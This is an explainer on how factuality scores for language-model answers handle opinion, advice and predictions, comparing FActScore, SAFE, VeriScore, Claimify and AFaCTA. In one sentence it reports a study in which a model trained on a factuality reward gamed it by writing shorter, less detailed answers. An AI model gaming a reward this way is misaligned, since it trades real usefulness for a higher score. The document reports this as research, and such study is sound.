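# Excluding unverifiable, subjective and forward-looking content from factuality scoring

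## What does a claim-level factuality score measure?

A factuality score estimates how much of a text is true. Researchers apply these scores mostly to long answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because those answers tend to mix correct statements with invented ones and take a long time to check by hand. Usually, software splits the answer into short statements called claims, looks for evidence on each, and reports the share that the evidence supports.

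Some of what a language model writes can't be checked against a reference. An answer about a back injury may name a muscle and give a typical recovery time, then add advice, a guess about the coming weeks and some encouragement. No reference work can show the encouragement to be true or false. Such text is called unverifiable content, and it includes opinion, advice, speculation, fiction and vague generalities. If it is scored, it usually counts against the answer. Many scoring methods remove it before checking starts, which changes both the score and what the score measures.

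### Splitting a text and checking the pieces

The method is called decompose-then-verify, and most later work follows the version in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). *FActScore* uses a unit smaller than the sentence because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, and a single verdict on a mixed sentence is either too harsh or too vague.

A claim extractor, which is a language model with suitable instructions, first rewrites the text as a list of "atomic facts", each a short sentence with one piece of information. ChatGPT biographies of about 155 words yielded 35 facts on average. For each fact, the software then fetches passages from a chosen knowledge source, in this case Wikipedia. A second model receives the passages and the fact, with the question "True or False?", and the score is the share of facts it judges true. These facts count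 as "supported", which means supported by that source, because Min and colleagues deliberately avoided asking whether a fact is true in some global sense.

People first scored the biographies by hand, at a cost of about $4 each, and gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine attached, 71.5%. The automated version came within two percentage points of those scores if the best variant was chosen for each chatbot.

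Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. According to *FactBench* (2024), a benchmark paper that ran SAFE for comparison, it reuses FActScore's extraction component and then checks whether each fact is relevant to the user's question before searching. Before the relevance check, SAFE prompts a model to replace pronouns with names, because a fact such as "His notable film credits include The Game" can be checked against the right Wikipedia article but is useless as a web query. It then sends five Google queries per fact and judges the fact from the short snippets returned. These snippets can omit supporting evidence. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE rejected the statement that Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays,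 although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it.

Both designs extract nearly everything. SAFE's relevance check discards some items, but it tests only whether a claim bears on the question, so a relevant opinion can still pass. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), the paper that made excluding unverifiable content an explicit aim, examined what the check removes. Across five texts, it discarded 11% of 211 claims. Of the discarded claims, 58% were relevant, including the construction dates of a castle in an answer about beautiful castles. The rest were tautologies or not claims at all. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to treat the relevance check as a substitute for a verifiability check.

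Extracting every claim did little damage when the texts were biographies. FActScore is based on the assumption that whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, and Min and colleagues chose biographies because the facts in them are mostly specific and objective. They warned that the score does not apply where facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable. Even so, 5 of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI facts they examined were subjective, and each lowered the score as much as a wrong birth date would have. One was a prediction that an actor's achievements would "surely prove to be" heroic, which the chatbot had taken from a journalist's tribute.

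The problem is much larger in less formulaic text. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on web pages, stories and forum posts as well as biographies, and the claims extracted for checking included "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". The second reports an event, but no search engine will find it. Their best-known example is an answer explaining to a five-year-old why beetroot is red. Extraction in the style of FActScore and SAFE produces six claims from it, including "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". VeriScore's extractor produces four and omits the cape comparison.

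Other users of SAFE had the same problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people can supervise AI systems, added a prompt before SAFE to remove personal opinions and other statements that a Google search could not settle. The older designs are still used, however. *OpenFActScore* (2025) reimplemented FActScore with open models and kept its assumptions, and *ElementCheck* (2026) still used SAFE as a baseline.

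### From verdicts to a number

Let T be the number of extracted claims and S the number of those that the evidence supports. Factual precision is

P = S / T

Precision alone is easy to satisfy. An answer with one correct fact scores 100%, and so does an answer with fifty correct facts and no mistakes, though the second is far harder to write. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model under training for a factuality reward took the easy route and produced much shorter, less detailed answers. SAFE therefore added a second quantity, and VeriScore adopted it:

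R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (R), so a low value in either lowers the score. An answer has full recall if it contains at least K supported claims, where K is a chosen target. If the number of supported claims, S, is zero, the score is zero.

The precision and recall formulas work only if S is a plain count. In the preprint by Song and colleagues, the formula for S already divides by the number of claims, so precision would be divided by that number twice and recall could not exceed 1/K. The published paper defines S as a count. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions.

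R in F1@K stands for recall, but it only compares a claim count with a target. Recall ordinarily compares an answer with everything it should have contained, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a reference list of that content for each question from retrieved documents. VeriScore sets the target at the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers in a given domain, which was 11 for everyday chatbot conversations and 32 for a set of fact-heavy questions. The target therefore depends on which models are compared. Amatya and colleagues found that using a different pool of models could change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

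### What two opinions do to the score

An example answer contains seven supported facts, one false claim and two opinions. The table gives its score under three ways of handling the opinions, with K set at 10.

| Treatment of the two opinions | S | T | P | R | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted, judged unsupported | 7 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Dropped before checking | 7 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
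| Extracted, judged supported | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Precision is a quarter higher in the second row than in the first. This relative increase equals the number of dropped items divided by the number kept, here 2/8. Recall doesn't change, because opinions never counted toward S. F1 rises from 0.70 to about 0.78.

The third row shows that opinions do not always lower the score. A search for "one of the best museums in the world" may well find a page that uses those words, and a lenient verifier will pass the claim. Dropping the opinions then lowers the score. Song and colleagues describe the unfair penalty as the main defect of extracting every claim. They are surely right about similes and family anecdotes, but extracting popular opinions can inflate the score instead.

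The filter's effect also depends on K. When S does not exceed K, F1@K reduces to 2S / (T + K), so a small change in T has little effect if K is large. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to be more factual, used K = 100. At that setting, dropping the opinions raises the example's score only from 0.127 to 0.130. The definition of recall matters too. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), a faster version of VeriScore, prints recall as min(T / K, 1), which counts extracted claims whether or not the evidence supports them. Under that definition, dropping the opinions raises precision but lowers recall, and the effects on F1 nearly cancel. With K = 10 again, F1 goes from 0.82 to 0.84.

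Min and colleagues' published figures allow a similar calculation on real answers, with irrelevant facts in place of opinions. Their annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, and the reported scores can be reproduced only by keeping those facts in the denominator. For ChatGPT, the labels were 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, with abstentions making up the rest. Dividing 50.0 by 85.8 gives the published score of 58.3%. Without the irrelevant facts, ChatGPT's score would be roughly 65%. PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person in question, would rise from 71.5% to roughly 85%. The order of the two systems stays the same, but the gap between them widens from 13 points to about 21, because removing a category of text raises the score most for the system that writes the most of it.

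The denominator also depends on how finely the extractor splits claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that two extractors that split the same claim into different numbers of pieces will produce different scores. Song and colleagues describe SAFE turning a remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If an extractor did the same to one of the seven true facts in the example, and all four pieces passed, then with the opinions dropped S would be 10 and T would be 11. F1@10 would rise from 0.78 to 0.95, a bigger change than the filter made.

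A filter can leave nothing to count. An answer that consists wholly of advice has T = 0, so its precision is undefined. F1@K scores it zero by convention, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. This convention can greatly affect comparisons. Amatya and colleagues tested a model that gave mostly one-word answers as a result of its training. On a set of general instructions, its average precision was 0.101 with the empty cases scored as zero and 0.781 with those cases left out.

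### The trade

Counting unverifiable content penalises an answer for text that no evidence could have supported. A comparison that helps a child understand a pigment lowers the score as much as a wrong date does, and a model can raise its score by writing like an encyclopedia regardless of the question. Removing this penalty is a good reason to filter such content out.

Excluding content narrows what the score covers. In the example, 0.70 was a poor measure, but it covered all ten items, while 0.875 covers only eight. The score would be 0.875 whether the two excluded opinions were sensible or dangerous advice, and it would be the same if the answer had contained twenty opinions. Min and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a FActScore also publish the abstention rate and the average number of facts per response, since precision doesn't reflect either. Neither figure shows how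 much text the filter removed.

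## What makes a statement verifiable?

People who build filters for unverifiable content have not agreed on what counts as verifiable, so a sentence can pass under one definition and fail under another. The meaning of "claim" also varies by field. Researchers who study argument use it for the point a writer is defending, which can be an opinion. In fact-checking, it usually means a statement that evidence could show to be true or false.

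### Three working definitions

Drawing on linguistics, VeriScore (Song et al.) defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with any details of time, place and identity a reader needs to pick it out in the real world. An event is a change, such as Jensen Huang founding NVIDIA in California in 1993, and a state is an ongoing condition, such as Westborough being a town in Worcester, Massachusetts.

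Song and colleagues call this a working definition rather than a formal one, because it is often unclear what counts as a single state. In one of their examples, a sentence saying that a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world could describe one state, or one event and two states. The definition also does little to exclude opinion. "The pizza is delicious" describes a state and has the same grammatical form as the sentence about Westborough, so VeriScore needs a separate exclusion for advice, fiction and subjective opinion.

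Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *AFaCTA*, start from evidence instead of grammar. AFaCTA is a tool that uses a language model to label sentences, mainly from political speeches, and its labels depend on three definitions:

- A fact is a statement that empirical evidence can objectively show to be true or false.
- An opinion is a judgement that someone draws from facts. Evidence can settle the underlying facts but not the judgement.
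- A factual claim is a statement that explicitly presents some verifiable fact, whatever else it contains.

In this usage, a "fact" can be false. The word "explicitly" keeps the third definition from covering nearly everything, since most opinions assume some fact. "The pizza is delicious" assumes that pizza is food, but it doesn't present that as information.

Under this definition, a statement is verifiable if it gives a fact-checker enough detail to guide the search for evidence. "Birmingham is small" is not verifiable because it sets no standard of smallness. Adding "compared to London" helps, but the comparison could concern area or population. "Birmingham is small in population size, compared to London" is verifiable because a fact-checker knows which two numbers to look up. Verifiability therefore comes in degrees. For the middle cases, Ni and colleagues let annotators answer "maybe"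 and then decide whether the sentence leans toward checkable fact or subjective opinion.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) adopted this definition in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* for Claimify, a claim extractor from Microsoft Research. They also gave their annotators a list of statements that don't meet it. "Try to show appreciation to your friends" is advice, "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" is speculation, and "This implies that John Smith is a courageous person" is interpretation. The normative statement "Technological progress should be inclusive" counts as opinion. Generic statements also fail, such as the statement that companies that put ethics first will produce socially responsible innovations.

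Annotators can apply a list like this more easily than a general principle, but some of the entries are questionable. The guidelines class "Leveraging AI is essential for maximizing productivity" as opinion, although economists measure productivity and could test whether firms without AI do as well. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) counts a similar statement, "Grammar schools don't aid social mobility," as a claim. Both sentences generalise about what produces a measurable result. They differ in degree, since the second is narrower and a fact-checker would probably know where to find the research.

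### Checkable in principle, checkable in practice, worth checking

Definitions of a claim often conflate three separate questions: whether evidence could exist, whether it can be obtained, and whether it is worth looking for.

During the 2015 UK election, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked". Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, who worked with the charity, found this definition insufficient as they considered more examples. "I woke up at 7am today" is either true or false, but a journalist has no practical way to find out which. The researchers therefore counted a statement as a claim only if fact-checkers could check it with readily available evidence, which excludes this example.

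Metropolitansky and Larson instead told annotators to ignore whether evidence exists and to consider only whether a sentence could be objectively verified. Each rule suits its setting, because Full Fact has limited staff who work from public information, while Claimify runs before any search and so can't take the results into account. VeriScore falls between the two. "My grandpa assembled a TV" fits Song and colleagues' definition because it describes a single event, but their annotators faulted SAFE for extracting it.

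If a filter keeps every claim that is checkable in principle, claims about private events reach the verifier, which finds no evidence and will usually count them as unsupported. A filter that drops claims when evidence looks hard to find may also drop invented details, since there is usually no evidence for them. The second error seems worse for text written by a language model, because the score is meant to detect invented details.

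Verifiability is separate from check-worthiness, which is whether a statement is worth checking. ClaimBuster, an earlier system for finding claims in American political debates, defined a claim as a sentence whose truth the general public would want to know. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues left that judgement to fact-checkers, because importance is subjective and changes over time. Claims about the European Union, for example, mattered much more in Britain after the 2016 referendum. Ni and colleagues add that importance varies from person to person. A climate scientist may find it self-evident that human-induced climate change is an immediate and severe threat, while a sceptic would want it checked.

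Ni and colleagues use tweets from CheckThat! 2021, a public dataset with check-worthiness labels, to show that a statement can be verifiable or check-worthy without being both. One tweet, labelled "check-worthy", accuses Democrats and the media of using the coronavirus to scare people, but no objective evidence can settle what they intended. Another, labelled "not check-worthy", reports that Italy's prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, has announced a national lockdown, which a newspaper archive would confirm in minutes.

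A third example is less convincing. Ni and colleagues describe Donald Trump's preference for well-done steak with ketchup as check-worthy because critics used it against him, but unverifiable because it is a personal preference. Other people can see what he orders in restaurants, and that is good evidence of what he likes. The preference may be private, but the difficulty is closer to a lack of available evidence than to the impossibility of settling the statement.

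### How fact-checkers state the rule

PolitiFact, an American organisation that rates the accuracy of politicians' statements, chooses what to check partly by asking whether a statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable". It says "We don't check opinions" and allows some licence for hyperbole in political speech. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* lists separate questions about whether the statement seems misleading or sounds wrong, whether it is significant, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true.

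The phrase "rooted in" leaves some room for judgement. Many opinions are rooted in verifiable facts, so the first half of the rule could admit statements that the second half excludes. The position on predictions seems firmer. An article from the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA about PolitiFact and its founder, Bill Adair, describes fact-checking as checking facts, "not opinions and predictions".

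Full Fact took a different view of predictions. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues worked with its fact-checkers to draw up seven categories: personal experience, quantities in the past or present, correlation or causation, current laws or rules, predictions, other claims, and sentences that are not claims. Eighty volunteers then sorted sentences from British political television into these categories. Predictions made up 4.4% of the 4,080 sentences on which a majority agreed, and personal experience made up 3.0%.

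To train software, the researchers had to reduce the seven categories to two, claim and non-claim, and they considered two versions. In the one they chose, predictions, quantities, causes and laws count as claims, but personal experience does not. In the narrower one, only quantities count as claims, and predictions and personal experience are removed from the data. Annotators agreed more often under the narrower version, but the fact-checkers cared more about not missing claims.

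The chosen version oddly counts the "other claims" category among the non-claims, even though it includes sentences like "She just lost a parliamentary vote", which a parliament's voting record would settle. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues give two reasons. Annotators often disagreed about whether a sentence was an "other" claim or no claim at all, and Full Fact seldom writes about voting records, quotations or opinion polls. The second reason concerns what is worth checking, which the scheme was supposed to leave out, though that seems difficult in a definition written for people with limited time.

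### Facts inside opinions

"MIT is one of the best universities in the world" could express admiration or make a claim about the university's standing. Ni and colleagues count it as verifiable because rankings and surveys offer evidence, and they consider "MIT is a good university" less verifiable. But they rate "Birmingham is small compared to London" only a "maybe" because it doesn't specify a measure. This seems inconsistent, since the first MIT sentence doesn't specify a ranking either.

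A ranking can show that MIT is near the top of a particular list, but whether the list measures what makes a university good is a matter of judgement. If a verifier uses a ranking to mark "MIT is one of the best universities" as supported, it has confirmed only a weaker claim. Ni and colleagues offer a more verifiable wording, "MIT is one of the best universities according to the QS ranking", which asserts only what the ranking can show.

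The phrase "I believe" can make it harder to decide whether a statement is verifiable. "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID", a statement about an antimalarial drug, is plainly verifiable, but adding "I believe" literally makes it a report about the speaker's mind. Existing schemes differ on such sentences. According to Ni and colleagues, *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (Alam, Shaar and colleagues, 2021) excluded all opinions from factual claims, while *LESA* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) included opinions with social impact.

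Ni and colleagues reject both approaches. Excluding all opinions exempts a false medical claim whenever the speaker adds a phrase such as "I think", even though the claim can do the same harm. "Social impact" is too ambiguous to apply consistently, and in practice it resembles check-worthiness. They instead keep any sentence that explicitly presents a checkable fact, even if the speaker presents it as an opinion.

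This is surely the right result for the hydroxychloroquine sentence, because listeners will take it as information about the drug. But the rule doesn't specify what the verifier should check. "The speaker believes that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" is probably true, but checking that wouldn't show whether the drug cures COVID. Someone has to remove "I believe" and check the rest, which also removes a hedge. A person who says "I believe the shop closes at six" commits to less than one who says "The shop closes at six", but the two statements are identical once "I believe" is removed.

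Praise and thanks often contain facts. In "I first want to thank my wife of 34 years, First Lady Rose Dunleavy", the gratitude isn't checkable, but the name and the length of the marriage are. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of strong leadership", which contains the claim that John is the CEO of Company X.

AFaCTA and Claimify both count a sentence that mixes verifiable and unverifiable content as containing a factual claim. AFaCTA labels the whole sentence, while Claimify rewrites it to keep only the part it classifies as verifiable. For example, Claimify removed "mind blowing" but kept the number in a sentence about neutron stars spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second.

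The rewritten version is better suited to claim-by-claim checking because the opinion is no longer attached to the fact. Sometimes, however, the remaining fact is less important than the opinion. The main point of the sentence about John is to praise his leadership, but only his job title is left to check.

### Causes, forecasts and fragments

According to one claim that Song and colleagues discuss, the 1868 impeachment of US President Andrew Johnson established for later politicians that they should impeach only over obvious and grave wrongdoing, not over political disputes. A fact-checker can confirm that the impeachment happened and study how later politicians approached the subject, but checking these separately doesn't establish that the first influenced the second. The same problem applies to the claim that a karate championship "solidified" a reputation.

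Full Fact's scheme and AFaCTA's instructions both include causal claims among those that can be checked, but their examples are easier to check than the sentence about Andrew Johnson's impeachment. Researchers can test "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility" by comparing people who had the vaccine with people who didn't. Johnson was impeached only once, so that kind of comparison isn't possible. A historian could still look for evidence, such as later members of Congress citing the case, so the sentence is more than an expression of taste. Supporting it would require an argument built from many documents.

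From a sentence on Islamic calligraphy, Claimify kept the statement that calligraphy developed various styles and scripts over time and across regions, but cut the interpretation that this reflected the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilisation. That cut seems reasonable, because the interpretation is broad enough to fit almost any evidence. The Johnson sentence is more specific, but a filter that treated all historical interpretation this way would remove it too.

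Predictions with a date also mix assertions that need different checks. Full Fact's example is a claim that, according to the IFS, a British economic research institute, school funding will have fallen by 5% in real terms by 2019 because of government policies. A fact-checker can check immediately whether the IFS said this, but has to wait for the 2019 figures to check whether funding fell by 5%. Those figures alone won't show whether government policies caused the fall. A filter that discards the whole sentence as a prediction also discards the assertion that the IFS said it, which isn't about the future.

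AFaCTA's instructions count specific predictions and pledges as facts, and Ni and colleagues accept "We are finally going to fix the darn roads" as verifiable. Claimify's annotation rules exclude speculation, but the examples are vague sentences about what AI "could" do, so it is unclear whether the rules also exclude a forecast with a number and a date.

Fragments can be harder still, because their grammar may not show what kind of statement they are. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources". Under the heading "Steps businesses should take", it is advice. Under "What the company did last year", it reports an action that someone could check. In their experiments, Claimify used only the five preceding sentences as context at every stage, so in a long list the heading may be outside that context.

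The table compares how four schemes treat the main kinds of difficult statement. "No specific rule" means the published definitions and examples don't settle the case.

| Kind of statement | Full Fact scheme | AFaCTA | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private experience | Not a claim | Claim if specific and objective | Left out | No specific rule |
| Opinion that states a fact | No specific rule | Whole sentence kept | Opinion left out | Factual part kept |
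| Cause and effect | Claim | Claim | Extracted in some cases | Interpretations left out |
| Specific prediction | Claim | Claim | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Advice | No specific rule | No specific rule | Left out | Left out |

Ni and colleagues took their categories of fact from Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, but their version includes specific, objective things that the speaker did. Read literally, it covers "I woke up at 7am today", an example that Full Fact's scheme excludes.

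### Does the line belong to the sentence?

Ni and colleagues argue that verifiability depends only on a sentence's content and sometimes on a little of the surrounding text, whereas check-worthiness depends on politics and society. This contrast is sound but incomplete, because their own examples and Claimify's show that verifiability also varies with circumstances.

Context can make a sentence checkable. "With the help of many of you, we got it done", from a governor's speech, can't be checked alone. The sentence before it shows that the governor means replacing a set of crime policies, which legislative records would confirm. Context can also be a reason to exclude a sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson told annotators that an introduction to a list usually contains no verifiable claim, giving the example "Climate change has had several significant economic effects, such as:". On its own,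 the same assertion would be broad but reasonable to check. The annotators leave it out because the list that follows supplies the details.

Sometimes the context does not show who is speaking. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence in which John emphasises the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The phrase could report a point John made, which a recording of his remarks could confirm, or it could be the writer's own interpretation.

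Whether a statement seems verifiable also depends on the reader. Ni and colleagues list sentences that were hard to judge. They accept as verifiable a promise that a state's roads would be "the envy of the nation", because the roads could be compared with those of other states. They reject a statement about "evil acts against innocent people", because people define evil differently, but people presumably also disagree about which roads are enviable. A better reason to reject the statement about evil acts is that it gives no place or date, though the promise about roads isn't very specific either.

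In another rejected sentence, a speaker calls a policy an "outrageous breach of our federal law". Ni and colleagues point out that the speaker cites no legal provision and that people interpret the law in different ways. But a specialist in the relevant law might know which provisions to consult, and so have enough detail to begin. Whether a sentence gives "enough information to guide a fact-checker" therefore depends on what the fact-checker already knows. Ni and colleagues specify a general fact-checker, which helps, but they still had their experts rely on common sense and settle disagreements by debate.

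Whether a statement is verifiable can depend on when it is checked. The forecast about school funding in 2019 concerned the future when Konstantinovskiy and colleagues published it in 2018, but it now concerns the past. The date a sentence refers to can also be unclear. Claimify set aside a statement that solar power could dominate the American electricity grid "as early as 10 years from now", partly because neither the question nor the surrounding text gave the current year. A fact-checker who had the publication date could at least work out when to check the prediction.

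These complications make no difference for many sentences. Under every definition here, the location of Westborough is checkable and advice to appreciate one's friends is not. In less clear cases, two teams using the same definition can keep different claims because they read different amounts of context, have different evidence or check in different years.

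## How do pipelines remove unverifiable content?

To remove unverifiable content, a pipeline's designer must turn a definition of verifiability into instructions for a language model. The designer has to decide how much text the model receives at once, whether it can edit a sentence or only keep or drop it, and how it should handle uncertain cases.

### One prompt and a sliding window

VeriScore extracts claims and filters out unverifiable content in a single step. For each sentence in a text, the software sends the model a short window containing up to three earlier sentences, the current sentence between two markers, and up to one later sentence. The model extracts claims only from the marked sentence and uses the others to replace pronouns and vague phrases. If the text answers a question, every window begins with that question. In other texts, if a paragraph has more than five sentences,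 the window begins with the paragraph's first sentence, because writers often name a person or place only once.

Song and colleagues prompt a model to extract as many "fine-grained facts" as possible, each checkable against reliable outside knowledge such as Wikipedia. The prompt excludes stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, subjective statements, suggestions, advice, instructions "and other such content", but biographical, historical and scientific texts do not count as stories or personal experiences. The model copies quotations word for word and ignores lists of references. If a sentence contains nothing that qualifies, the model writes "No verifiable claim."

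The phrase "other such content" leaves a lot to the model's judgement, so the worked examples in the prompt matter. The version of the prompt for answers to questions has ten, and the version for other texts has thirteen. In one example, a writer quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett saying "you can't get your youth back" and speculates that NBA history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The correct output is the single claim that Garnett said those words. In another, someone comes home to find two relatives arguing over an open box of wedding cake samples. These events are specific but private, so the correct output is "No verifiable claim."

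A third example is harder to derive from the written rules. A sentence about the sweet potato yields five claims, including that its roots are sweet-tasting. Taste is a matter of perception, so a model following the ban on subjective statements could reasonably omit this claim. Including it still seems right, because reference works describe the plant that way.

GPT-4, used as the extractor, produced an average of 2.31 claims per sentence for continuations of non-fiction books, 0.92 for everyday chatbot conversations and 0.03 for short stories. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so a typical story yielded about one claim. Song and colleagues take this variation as evidence that the extractor distinguishes verifiable from unverifiable text. It does show that the model responds to the type of text, but an average can't show whether the model dropped the right sentences within a text.

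Evaluating 400 responses with the prompted version cost Song and colleagues $1,038, so they trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4's extraction. The correct output was "No verifiable claim." for 31,819 of the 99,592 training examples. Such examples made up nearly half of the data before the researchers randomly discarded half of them. The small model performs about as well as GPT-4 in most cases, but it sometimes extracts claims from text after the marked sentence.

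### Claimify's three stages

Claimify takes a question and an answer, splits the answer into sentences, and passes each sentence through the Selection, Disambiguation and Decomposition stages, in that order. Each stage has its own prompt.

In Selection, the model reports that a sentence contains nothing verifiable, edits it to keep only the verifiable part, or returns it unchanged. The model also sees the five sentences before and the five after, which helps it recognise introductions and conclusions that only announce or repeat what nearby sentences say in detail. In the prompt, Metropolitansky and Larson instruct the model to disregard whether a statement is true, relevant, ambiguous or accompanied by a citation, and to exclude statements about missing information, such as a remark that a dataset doesn't cover some subject.

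The selection step dropped a sentence saying that regenerative medicine "could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan", on the grounds that "could" signals speculation. It also dropped a statement that many archaeological discoveries this century have changed our understanding of human history, because the statement named no discovery and only introduced the examples that followed. It shortened a sentence about threatened organisms, keeping the part about logging, mining, grazing and climate change and removing the second half, which said the organisms might not survive without conservation.

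The model makes each Selection decision three times, and a sentence goes forward if at least two of the three outputs find verifiable content. Disambiguation uses the same rule. Suppose the model would pass a borderline sentence on 80% of single attempts, independently each time. The chance of at least two passes in three is then

3(0.8)² − 2(0.8)³ = 0.896

The sentence would survive both stages about 80% of the time, compared with 64% if each stage relied on one attempt. Voting therefore reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the prompt encourages, because all three attempts use the same prompt.

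In the disambiguation step, the model checks for two kinds of ambiguity. In referential ambiguity, it is unclear what a word refers to, as with "they" or "next year". In structural ambiguity, the grammar allows more than one reading. If the question and the five preceding sentences settle the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence clearly. The meaning counts as settled if a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation. Vague wording, such as "involved in the early days", does not count as ambiguous, so it passes.

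If readers probably wouldn't agree on what a sentence means, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It discarded the list item "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018" because Taniguchi may have made the announcement or created the project. On either reading, someone announced a winning project that day, and a fact-checker could confirm it. Claimify also discarded an item that credited Niels Bohr, Erwin Schrödinger and others with developing quantum mechanics and electron shell theory, because it was unclear who had worked on which.

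This rule is strict, but Claimify seldom applies it. For one analysis, Metropolitansky and Larson excluded sentences that failed Disambiguation, along with invalid sentences such as questions, fragments and reference entries. Together, these made up 9% of 6,490 sentences. Invalid sentences alone made up 8%, so Disambiguation removed only about 1% of otherwise usable sentences.

If an extractor guesses the wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence, the verifier may reject a claim the writer never made, and the answer loses credit for the extractor's mistake. Discarding the sentence avoids this, but it also means that badly written parts of an answer can go unchecked.

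Decomposition splits the remaining text into separate claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". It also acts as a last filter, because its prompt repeats several examples of unverifiable sentences. Only 0.8% of sentences that reach this stage produce no claims.

The prompts for the first and last stages, Selection and Decomposition, treat the word "pivotal" inconsistently. A Selection example changes "playing a pivotal role in Project Green" to "playing a role", which treats "pivotal" as opinion. A Decomposition example lists the statement that John Smith's guidance "has been pivotal in the growth of successful startups" as a verifiable claim, although Selection would usually have removed the word before Decomposition began.

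How a pipeline treats reported opinion has a larger effect on the number of claims. Claimify keeps "Jane emphasizes the importance of collaboration and perseverance" because someone could check whether Jane did so. In one Decomposition example, a sentence reports that two people discussed how mentorship and networking can help careers, for instance through promotions and raises. Claimify splits this sentence into twelve claims about who discussed what. It would probably have extracted nothing if the writer had asserted that mentorship helps careers, so attributing an opinion to someone can add twelve claims to the denominator.

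### Labels for whole sentences

AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT classify sentences without editing them. Ni and colleagues built AFaCTA to help people label training data, so it does not produce a factuality score, but its output can serve as a filter. For each sentence, the model receives one sentence of context on either side and works through three steps:

- **Direct answer.** The model says yes or no to whether the sentence contains any objective information.
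- **Fact extraction.** The model separates objective from subjective content, writes out the factual part, explains whether it is verifiable, and assigns it to one of five categories of fact or to none.
- **Debate.** One prompt produces an argument that the sentence contains objective information, and another produces an argument that it does not. A further prompt asks which argument is stronger. The software runs this last prompt twice with the arguments in opposite positions, because models acting as judges tend to favour a particular position.

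The first two steps count as one vote each and the two debate judgements as half a vote each, for a total of three. A sentence is labelled a factual claim if it gets more than 1.5 votes. A tie is possible only if the first two steps disagree and the debate verdict changes when the arguments are swapped. Ni and colleagues label ties as non-factual, a choice they describe as random, and recommend that people review such sentences in practice.

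AFaCTA's vote combines different ways of reasoning, while Claimify's repeats one prompt, but each method has its own weaknesses. With two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Zephyr-7B, the debate verdict changed with the order of the arguments in 99% and 97% of cases, so the debate contributed almost nothing. In the example debate that Ni and colleagues print, the sentence under discussion gives thanks that a storm killed nobody, but both arguments concern a different sentence, about disaster declarations. The model may have lost track of its target, or the paper may contain a copying error.

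AFaCTA is designed to send a sentence to human reviewers unless the model's votes on it are unanimous. GPT-4's votes were unanimous for 49% of the test sentences from political speeches. A fully automatic scoring pipeline can't have people review every answer, so it has to rely on weaker evidence to keep or drop the rest.

Factcheck-GPT, a fact-checking system by Wang and colleagues, has a simpler classifier. As Metropolitansky and Larson describe it, the model labels each sentence as a factual claim, an opinion, a non-claim such as a question or an instruction, or other. It receives no surrounding text, which is a serious limitation for short answers. Claimify's prompt gives the example of "John", which is a checkable statement only when read as the answer to "Who is the CEO of Company X?"

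These labels apply to whole sentences, so if a sentence contains both a date and a compliment, a later step has to separate them. Otherwise, the compliment also goes to the verifier.

### Filtering after extraction

SAFE works in the opposite order, extracting claims and then checking their relevance. According to Song and colleagues, Wei and colleagues justified the relevance check with an answer about the Eiffel Tower that included the claim that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, say they never saw a model include an irrelevant claim like this. They also estimate that the templates for rewriting claims and checking relevance cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, not counting the text the software inserts into them.

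The castle claim that SAFE discarded comes from a forum discussion. Someone asked how richly decorated castles had looked inside and whether a few were especially beautiful. One reply mentioned Castello Maniace in Sicily, built between 1232 and 1239. According to the same reply, this castle doesn't reveal much about what others looked like, which may explain why SAFE labeled the dates irrelevant. But the person had asked for examples, and a reference work could confirm the dates.

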